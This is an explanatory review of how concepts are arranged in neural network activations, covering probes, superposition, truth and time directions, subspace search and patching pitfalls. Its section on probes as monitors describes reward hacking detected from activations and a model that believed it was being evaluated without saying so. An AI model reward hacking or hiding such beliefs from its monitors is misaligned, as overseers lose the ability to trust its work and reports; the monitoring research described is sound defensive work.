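# The Geometry of Concepts in Neural Network Activations: Probes, Subspaces and Manifolds

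## Activations as points in a space

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds them using weights set during training. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one piece of the input. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and the four thousand or so that a mid-sized language model computes for each word fix a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. Activation geometry is the study of where the points for different inputs fall. It is part of interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, and it usually deals with families of related concepts, such as colours, years or months. The points for a family may lie along a line, round a ring or in separate clumps. Goodfire's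 *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from an interpretability company, lists reported cases that include months in a loop and colours on a smooth surface ordered by hue, saturation and lightness.

### From a token to an activation

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model processes them. A lookup table first gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The attention layer consists of parallel units called attention heads, which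 take information from one token's vector and add it to another's. After the last block, a final matrix converts each token's vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and "the activation of a token at layer 10" usually means that token's residual stream after ten layers. A model with 96 layers yields 96 points for every token. The word "bank" starts from the same embedding in every sentence, but its vectors in different sentences grow further apart over the layers as attention adds different context.

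The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, far fewer than the number of neurons (the internal units of MLP layers) that write to it. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have already written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

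The individual numbers in the residual stream mean nothing by themselves, because rotating the whole space, and every weight matrix to match, would change the numbers but not the model's outputs. The rotation would preserve lengths, angles and distances, so researchers describe the residual stream geometrically rather than coordinate by coordinate. Individual coordinates do have a special status inside an MLP, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

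### Projections, angles and principal components

Layers read from the residual stream through dot products. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It also equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Guha (2026) points out in *Representational Capacity* that a layer's weights therefore act as scaled measurements of similarity. The cosine does not depend on length. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for orthogonal vectors, which are at right angles. A direction is a vector of length 1. The dot product of an activation with a direction is the activation's projection, a single number that measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

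In an invented model, each activation has three numbers. This example uses four activations, A to D, and two directions, d = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and e = (0.71, −0.71, 0). The projection of A = (5, 5, 4) onto d is 5 × 2/3 + 5 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 8.

| Activation | Projection onto d | Projection onto e |
|---|---|---|
| A = (5, 5, 4) | 8 | 0 |
| B = (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| C = (4, 2, 3) | 5 | 1.41 |
| D = (2, 4, 3) | 5 | −1.41 |

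C and D are 2.83 apart but have the same projection onto d, so they can't be told apart by that projection alone. The directions d and e are orthogonal because their dot product is 0.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions when none are given. It subtracts the average of all the points, here (3, 3, 3), and takes the direction along which the results vary most as the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance orthogonal to all the earlier ones. For these four points, the first component is d, with a variance (the mean squared distance from the average along that direction) of 4.5, which is 82 per cent of the total. The second is e, with a variance of 1. The third has a variance of 0, so the points lie in a plane and two numbers are enough to locate each one.

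Subtracting the average also changes the angles between vectors. The cosine between A and B is 0.90 before the subtraction and −1 after it, because they lie on opposite sides of the average. A claim that two concepts point the same way is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the origin.

Researchers usually plot real activations using only the first two or three components out of thousands. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah warns against treating the rest as noise when the first few make a clean picture, since the discarded components may help determine the distances between points.

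### Features and the room for them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it has one or more numerical values. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs, and calls the feature active on those inputs. For example, the value of a whole number is a feature with one number that is active only on number tokens, while a position on a circle is a feature with two numbers.

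Researchers have not settled which functions of the input should count as features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions. The first allows any function of the input, including arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second is limited to properties that people can understand, so it leaves out any that a network has discovered but people have not. They worked with the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, prefer to reserve the word for units that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. The choice of definition affects how many features are counted, since seven weekdays arranged in a loop may be one feature or seven.

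In the simplest account, every feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. If the directions are orthogonal, projecting the activation onto one of them recovers that feature's value without interference from the others. But a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. In superposition, a network stores more features than dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This causes interference, because an active feature then has a small projection onto the directions of other features.

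Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in networks small enough to plot. Each network compressed five feature values x into two numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructed them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the columns of W are the feature directions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of the inputs, the network stored four features, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming the corners of a pentagon.

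The pentagon's angles show why the scheme works only if features are rarely active together. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and corners further apart have a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active with value 1, the read-outs of its neighbours are 0.31 and those of the other two are −0.81. A bias b of −0.31 cancels the positive read-outs, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. If two features two corners apart are both active with value 1, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points at the corner between them. After the bias and ReLU, the only read-out left is that of the feature at this corner, which is not active.

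Only a few directions fit far apart in two dimensions, but in high dimensions even randomly chosen directions are usually nearly perpendicular. Each entry of a random unit vector in d dimensions has a size of about 1/√d, so the dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms of size about 1/d with random signs. These terms mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1/√d. That is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta. A dot product of 0.016 corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. *SynthSAEBench*, a 2026 benchmark of artificial features, starts from random vectors and relies on the same scaling.

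The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Guha used simulations to fit a formula for the largest cosine between any two of k random directions in d dimensions, about √(3.03 ln k / d). For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 0.10, which means every pair is at least 84 degrees apart. If a network can tolerate cosines of up to 0.20, the formula allows about 10²⁴ directions.

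At tight tolerances, more directions fit if they are placed deliberately than if they are chosen at random. Guha estimates that Llama 2 7B has room for about 40 million directions at a tolerance of 0.0645. This estimate is uncertain because it is extrapolated from optimised sets of at most 32,000 vectors, and a simpler version of the formula, which fits those sets nearly as well, gives about two billion.

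Interference accumulates when several features are active at once, so having room for their directions is not sufficient. If k features are active, each pairwise overlap has to stay below about 1/k of the tolerable error. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, for linear read-outs, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A layer can therefore hold exponentially many features that simple projections still recover, provided that few are active together. Their proof also distinguishes the direction in which a network stores a feature from the direction that best reads it. Two features can have strongly overlapping storage directions as long as the reading direction for each is nearly orthogonal to the storage direction of the other.

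In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found strong superposition in four families of open language models, which have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions.

The accounts above treat overlap as a nuisance. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) recalls a view from the 1980s that overlap between related concepts is useful, because what a network learns about one carries over to the other. On that view, the angles between related concepts hold information and are worth measuring.

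### Reading, arrangement and use

Three questions about a concept need separate answers: whether researchers can read it from the activations, how its values are arranged there, and whether the model uses that arrangement to produce its output.

A linear probe can detect a property perfectly without revealing how the activations that share it are arranged. Imagine a three-dimensional space in which every weekday has height 1, every other word has height 0, and the seven days stand in order round a circle. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activations, would learn the vertical direction and separate weekdays from other words without error. If the days were shuffled round the circle, the probe would score the same, because all seven would still have height 1. Seven separate probes, one for each day, would also score the same once retrained on the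 new arrangement. Engels and colleagues found the days in sequence round a loop in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

A network may not use a property that a probe can read from its activations. The property may be readable only because an earlier step left it behind, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in a survey of the field. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between readability and use in both directions, in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but replacing those activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens changed the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count.

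The replacement in that experiment is called activation patching, and it is the basic test of whether a model uses the information in an activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation, at a chosen layer and token, with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the model uses information about the landmark carried by that activation. Repeating the swap across layers and tokens maps where this information matters. The map covers only what differs between the prompts. Both are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the test cannot find the parts of the model that handle English.

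The results also depend on the direction of copying. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it identifies which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way identifies which are necessary. For example, if either of two components is enough by itself, breaking one has no effect, whereas a behaviour that needs both won't return when only one is restored.

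When component A feeds component B, patching each separately also does not generally reveal whether changing A would change B's effect. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured this in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small and found that B's effect changed by a median of only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. The result is reassuring, but it covers one link in one small model, and they treat it as exploratory.

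Swapping a whole activation between two runs shows that something in it matters, but that could be the loop of weekdays or anything else that differs between the runs. To test whether the loop matters, researchers have to change only the activation's position on it. For example, they can move the activation for Monday to Thursday's place on the loop and see whether the model's answer to "two days from Monday" changes from Wednesday to Saturday.

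## What a probe for a single fact measures

Most attempts to read activations have begun with a single fact about the input, such as whether a statement is true or what year a song came out. The usual tool is a linear probe, which is a classifier for yes-or-no facts and a regression for quantities. Training the probe doesn't change the network's weights.

### From labelled activations to a test score

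For a yes-or-no property, the probe is usually a logistic regression. It takes the dot product of the activation x with a weight vector w, adds a constant b and turns the result into a probability:

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability of the correct labels. The probe outputs yes when w·x + b is above zero, so it uses only the activation's projection onto w.

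For a quantity, linear regression predicts the value directly. A probe with thousands of weights can easily fit accidents of its training data, so Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If each row of A is an activation and Y holds the labels, ridge regression minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

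W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. They ran each work's title and creator through Llama 2 and saved the residual stream at the last token after every layer. For the 7B model, this gives a table with 31,321 rows and 4,096 columns for each layer. They fitted the probe's weights on some of the rows and predicted the dates for the rest. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 minus the probe's total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average date. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. At 60 per cent of the model's depth, the test R² was 0.788 for the 7B model and 0.885 for the 70B model.

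The difference in means, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones, and computing it requires no optimisation. Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Truth* that it can match a concept's direction better than logistic regression weights do. An invented model with two dimensions shows why. It stores truth along t = (1, 0), with value 1 for true and −1 for false, and sentence length along f = (0.6, 0.8), with value 2 for long and −2 for short. The last column of the table uses r = (0.8, −0.6), orthogonal to f.

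| Statement | Activation | Projection onto t | Projection onto r |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| True, short | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| False, long | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| False, short | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −0.8 |

The difference in means is (2, 0), exactly along t. But t classifies badly because length also affects the score, so the short true statement scores lower than the long false one. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to r, which separates the two groups perfectly but is 37 degrees away from t.

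The direction r is better than t for reading truth but worse for changing it. Adding 2t to the activation of the long false statement gives exactly the activation of the long true one. Moving the false statement's activation along r until its probe score matches that of a true statement also reduces its length value from 2 to 0.8. Marks and Tegmark keep θ as the concept's direction, but when the test data resemble the training data, they classify with σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance of the activations around their group averages. This correction tilts the read-out towards r.

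### Two claims about storage

The linear representation hypothesis goes beyond what probes can read and concerns how networks store concepts. It combines two claims. One is that each concept has a single dimension, so that its value is one number along one direction. The other is that an activation is a sparse sum of such concepts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the sum as

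f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

where the a's are directions, the z's are the concepts' values and at most K of the values differ from zero for any input.

Either claim can fail while the other holds. If the weekdays lie on a loop, the first claim fails, but the activation could still be a sparse sum in which one term is a position on the loop. Conversely, probes can read several concepts, each along its own direction, even when those directions do not decompose the activation into a sum. For example, projecting the activation (x, y) onto three directions can recover x, y and, up to scale, x + y, but adding the three directions, weighted by those values, does not give back (x, y).

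Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave three reasons to expect networks to store concepts linearly. First, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so a layer that detects a pattern most naturally writes the result along a direction. Second, a later layer can read that direction with one set of weights, whereas other formats may need further computation. Third, whatever the network learns to do with a direction also applies to combinations of concepts that did not appear in training.

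*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes the idea precise using pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". It calls a concept linear if the differences between the output vectors of such pairs all point the same way. The paper proves that this direction serves as a linear probe, and that adding a matching direction to the model's internal vectors changes the concept in the output. Experiments found such directions in Llama 2.

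Peng and colleagues derived predictions from the second claim. They proved that if a sufficiently varied sparse sum exists, any smaller dictionary of directions that rebuilds the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which learn such dictionaries from data, on two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components. A fixed stock of directions would produce this stability. But every dictionary in the comparison consists of single directions, so the result does not rule out concepts of another shape.

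In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis, and evidence of this kind bears on them differently. The weak version holds that networks represent some or many features as directions, and Smith considers it well supported. The strong version holds that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Finding many linear features does not establish the strong version, because researchers may be finding them only because their tools search for nothing else. Smith also separates both versions from the assumption that every direction has a meaning people can understand. For example, a counter used in an internal procedure could have its own direction but correspond to nothing in the text. Some knowledge may also have no direction. A network could move a chess knight correctly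 because of how its circuits behave, without storing the rule anywhere.

### Truth

Marks and Tegmark asked whether Llama 2 has one direction for truth across different topics and sentence forms. Earlier truth probes had failed on statements containing "not", which suggested that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data. Marks and Tegmark therefore built datasets of simple statements. Each dataset used a fixed template to state which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They added negated versions and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or".

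Truth also has to be separated from probability, since language models learn to predict probable text. For plain statements about cities, truth and the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to the statement correlate at 0.85. For the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that had learned probability would therefore tend to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

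The researchers used activation patching to choose where to probe. Their prompt ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked the model for a verdict. They then copied in activations, one at a time, from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In the 13B model, three groups of copied activations pushed the verdict towards "TRUE": those at the city's name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and just before the answer. The researchers studied the middle group, which comes late enough to carry information about the whole statement.

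In the 13B and 70B models, the first two principal components of these activations separated true from false statements. The direction of separation was often the same across datasets, but not always. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model and in the same direction in the 70B model. In the 13B model, statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and then in the same direction in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models and earlier layers represent something like close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association goes with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. Training a probe on both kinds of statement helps keep it from learning association instead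 of truth.

Probes trained on one dataset also worked on others, and difference-in-means probes generalised as well as the other probes. When Marks and Tegmark changed activations along each probe's direction, the difference-in-means directions had more influence on the output than the others, making the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is much better evidence than accuracy alone. However, the tests used short, uncontroversial statements whose truth or falsehood the models had almost certainly learned, so they do not show that the same direction would detect a deliberate lie.

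### Place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets: places in the world, the United States and New York City, the death years of historical figures, the release dates described above, and the publication dates of news headlines. For Llama 2 70B they obtained these results:

| Dataset | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Proximity error | Proximity error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
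| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The nonlinear probe was a small network with 256 neurons. The proximity error for a name is the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to its correct answer than its own prediction is, and random guessing gives 0.5. Asking the model for a place's coordinates or a work's release date made little difference to the scores, so the information seems to be present as soon as the model has read the name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

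The last column reports a test of another explanation, that the model stores only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then score well by multiplying each country's direction by that country's latitude and adding the results, but the map would exist only in the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with a whole block of data left out, such as a country, state or decade, and tested them on that block. Errors rose for places but stayed clearly below chance, except in New York, where they came close to it. For countries and US states, the probes tended to put the missing block in roughly the right direction on the map but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They could not rule out that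 the model instead stores a hierarchy of regions that cuts across borders.

The small gap between linear and nonlinear probes shows that a linear probe can decode place and time, but not that the model represents them linearly. The researchers took it as strong evidence of linear representation, or at least of linear decodability. If a model placed the years at equal intervals around a half circle, the best linear probe would still reach an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986, with its errors concentrated near the ends and in two stretches between them. A nonlinear probe could improve on that by at most 0.014, close to the gain of 0.015 for world places in the table. Researchers at Anthropic found a real case in which a linear probe recovers the number of characters in a line of text with an R² of 0.985, although the model does not store the count along one straight line in its activations.

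*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalyzed 29,503 of the works and 17,381 of the US places in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, using a method that does not assume the representation lies along a straight line. The original probe predicted the year itself, while the new one looks for several functions of the year that a linear read-out can predict and uses them together as coordinates. For Llama 2 7B, this produces a curve for time and a surface for space. The 2023 scores are still valid measurements of how well a linear read-out works.

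### What the probe contributes

A probe is a trained model, and it can learn a task that the network does not perform. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes with 2,049 parameters on 64 sentences each. Success on those 64 sentences would tell us nothing about the network, so the evidence has to come from the test sentences and from whether the probe's direction stays stable when the training sentences change.

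A probe that has memorised words from its training data can still score well on new examples that contain the same words. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels follow no linguistic rule, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so much of its high score could come from memorisation. In their experiments on the language model ELMo, linear and nonlinear probes identified parts of speech about equally well, but the linear probes were far more selective.

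An untrained network provides another baseline. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probing and several other methods can yield plausible findings even on networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics detected responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. This can happen with probes partly because a random network still gives different words different vectors, which may be enough for the probe itself to learn the labels. Only the accuracy a probe gains over its accuracy on such a network can be credited to training.

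Even a selective probe on a trained model may pick up information that the model never uses. For example, a count could be read from the last-layer object tokens of the vision transformers, but it did not affect the answer. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) therefore treat probes as detectors of correlations rather than causal variables. Gurnee and Tegmark likewise caution that the directions their own probes found might combine simpler features that the model does use. For truth, Marks and Tegmark address this gap with interventions, since higher probe accuracy could not show that the model uses the information.

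The scores of separate probes also don't show how their concepts relate. If the weekdays were shuffled around their circle, a separate probe for each day could score just as well. To measure such relations, Reblitz-Richardson compared the weight vectors of six probes, each trained to distinguish one kind of moral content from neutral text, and found an average cosine of about 0.26. Most probing studies don't compare their probes in this way.

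### Probes as monitors

Using a probe to monitor a model requires less evidence than using it to explain the model's behaviour. A monitor only has to separate bad behaviour from good on new inputs, so it can rely on a reliable correlate even if the model doesn't use it. A linear probe also adds little computation, since it needs only one dot product with activations the model already computes.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the grader, instead of doing the task. Goodfire judged that between 50 and 96 per cent of runs contained reward hacking across three open models and three benchmarks. It found a direction associated with reward hacking by computing a difference in means from simple artificial coding examples. The internet passages that activated this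 direction most strongly included one about computers designed to do well on speed tests and another about a network that cheated by hiding information in images. Probes caught cases that a second language model missed when it read the first model's written reasoning, and they generalised well beyond their training data. These results support Goodfire's claim that the probes can monitor training runs. They do not establish that the models "know" they are reward hacking, because passages that activate a direction show what it correlates with, not what the model does with it.

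Demand for such tools has grown because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely towards work that can help safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore calls for better white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly. The team's production monitors increasingly build on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

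*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. Used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. To look for that belief with a probe, someone would have had to think of it beforehand and collect labelled examples. The autoencoder does not require this, but its training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

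## Concepts that need more than one direction

A probe for a single fact computes one number from an activation. One number may not be enough for a concept with many values, such as the day of the week or the country a text is about. For such concepts, researchers usually look for a flat region of activation space that contains all the values, and describe it with a starting point and a few directions.

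### Flat regions and their offset

A linear subspace is the set of all points reachable from the origin by moving along a fixed set of directions. If k directions form the columns of a matrix L, these are the points Lq, where q is a list of k coordinates. An affine subspace is a linear subspace shifted by a fixed vector b, so it contains the points Lq + b.

In the imaginary space used earlier, every weekday has height 1, every other word has height 0, and the days lie on a circle. The columns of L are the two horizontal directions, and b is (0, 0, 1). The coordinates q distinguish one day from another, while b distinguishes weekdays from all other words. If b were zero, the plane would pass through the other words instead, and a point with Monday's horizontal position would not be a weekday. The smallest linear subspace that contains the days is the whole three-dimensional space.

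The offset cancels out when a researcher swaps one weekday for another, since both have it, but it matters when the researcher writes a weekday into an activation that had none. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, tested this on concepts such as animals, countries and days in four language models. They drew random points from the subspaces that different methods had found, moved the models' activations towards those points, and checked whether the resulting text mentioned the concept and covered its range. Subspaces centred on the concept's average activation did better than subspaces with the same directions that passed through the origin. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, points scattered in all directions around the average did nearly as well as points from the fitted subspaces, so most of the benefit came from the offset b. In the other models the scattered points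 did much worse, so the directions in L mattered too.

### Finding the subspace

The simplest method is PCA on activations from examples of the concept. The average activation gives b and the first k components give L. But PCA finds the directions along which the examples vary most, and these may have little to do with the concept. In the invented model from earlier, where statements vary in truth and length, the first component lies 7 degrees from the length direction and 46 degrees from the truth direction.

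The researcher first averages the activations for each value of the concept, which removes much of the unrelated variation. The researcher then subtracts these averages from one another in pairs and applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the differences. SVD finds orthogonal directions in order of how much of the vectors' total squared length they capture, like PCA without subtracting the mean. The seven days of the week give 21 differences, which span at most six dimensions. With only two values, the method reduces to the difference in means.

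SVD also works on the weights of a linear probe with one weight vector per value. The resulting subspace contains the directions that best separate the values. These can differ from the directions in which the model stores the values, as they did in the invented model.

None of these methods checks whether the model uses the subspace. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, selects a subspace by its effect on the output. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about a value that the model computes on the way to its answer. The hypothesis predicts how the answer should change if that value alone changed. The researcher then runs the model on two prompts, a base and a source, and replaces part of the base activation:

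h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

R has k orthonormal columns, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Multiplying the difference by Rᵀ gives its k coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying those by R turns them back into a vector. Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the model, to make the patched outputs match the predictions. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new prompt pairs on which they match. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) describes training R to switch a model's output from "metaphorical" to "literal" when the source was literal, and from "literal" to "metaphorical" when the source was a metaphor.

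In ordinary DAS, the researcher must choose k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which rotates the whole space and learns a mask that determines how much of each rotated coordinate to swap. This extra freedom makes overfitting easier. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a model. The learned subspaces had 2,137 and 2,102 dimensions, over half of the activation's dimensions. On held-out problems, swapping them produced the predicted answer only 1.6 and 12.5 per cent of the time.

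Using curved maps instead of flat subspaces would add still more freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that practically any network can match any algorithm if the map between activations and hypothesised values is unrestricted. A successful DAS result is therefore informative only because DAS is restricted to flat subspaces.

### Patches that open an unused pathway

Even in a flat subspace, a patch can succeed without changing anything the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that has three hidden units. Given a number x, the network computes h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third carries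 x to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between the first two units, from a run on 5 into a run on 1. The hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had changed, although the third unit is still 1. This happens because the patch converts a difference in the disconnected unit into activation of the dormant one.

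Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct answer is Mary, and the model relies partly on a signal about which name came first. They used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after it. An earlier study had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

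| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference, whereas replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened it. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on its output. Most of the patch's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions. They concluded that the patch had activated a dormant pathway. After further tests, they accepted that the model does use the direction in the residual stream.

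In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They regard a patch that switches only 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, especially since DAS reached about 70 per cent in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without switching the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training each direction on a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. This second criticism is strong because a direction trained this way may only produce one particular answer.

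Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it would reject even the third unit of the three-unit network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, this calculation leaves that part at its reduced length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the output of 5, but rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, so the rescaled test does not distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the units' roles in the example depend on the choice of axes. They base their case on GPT-2, where the MLP and the residual stream are separate parts of the model.

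Another odd result in the table is that the DAS direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this can happen. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the three-unit network, replacing the entire hidden activation raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Patching only the direction (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) raises it by 8.3, and patching everything orthogonal to that direction lowers it by 4.3.

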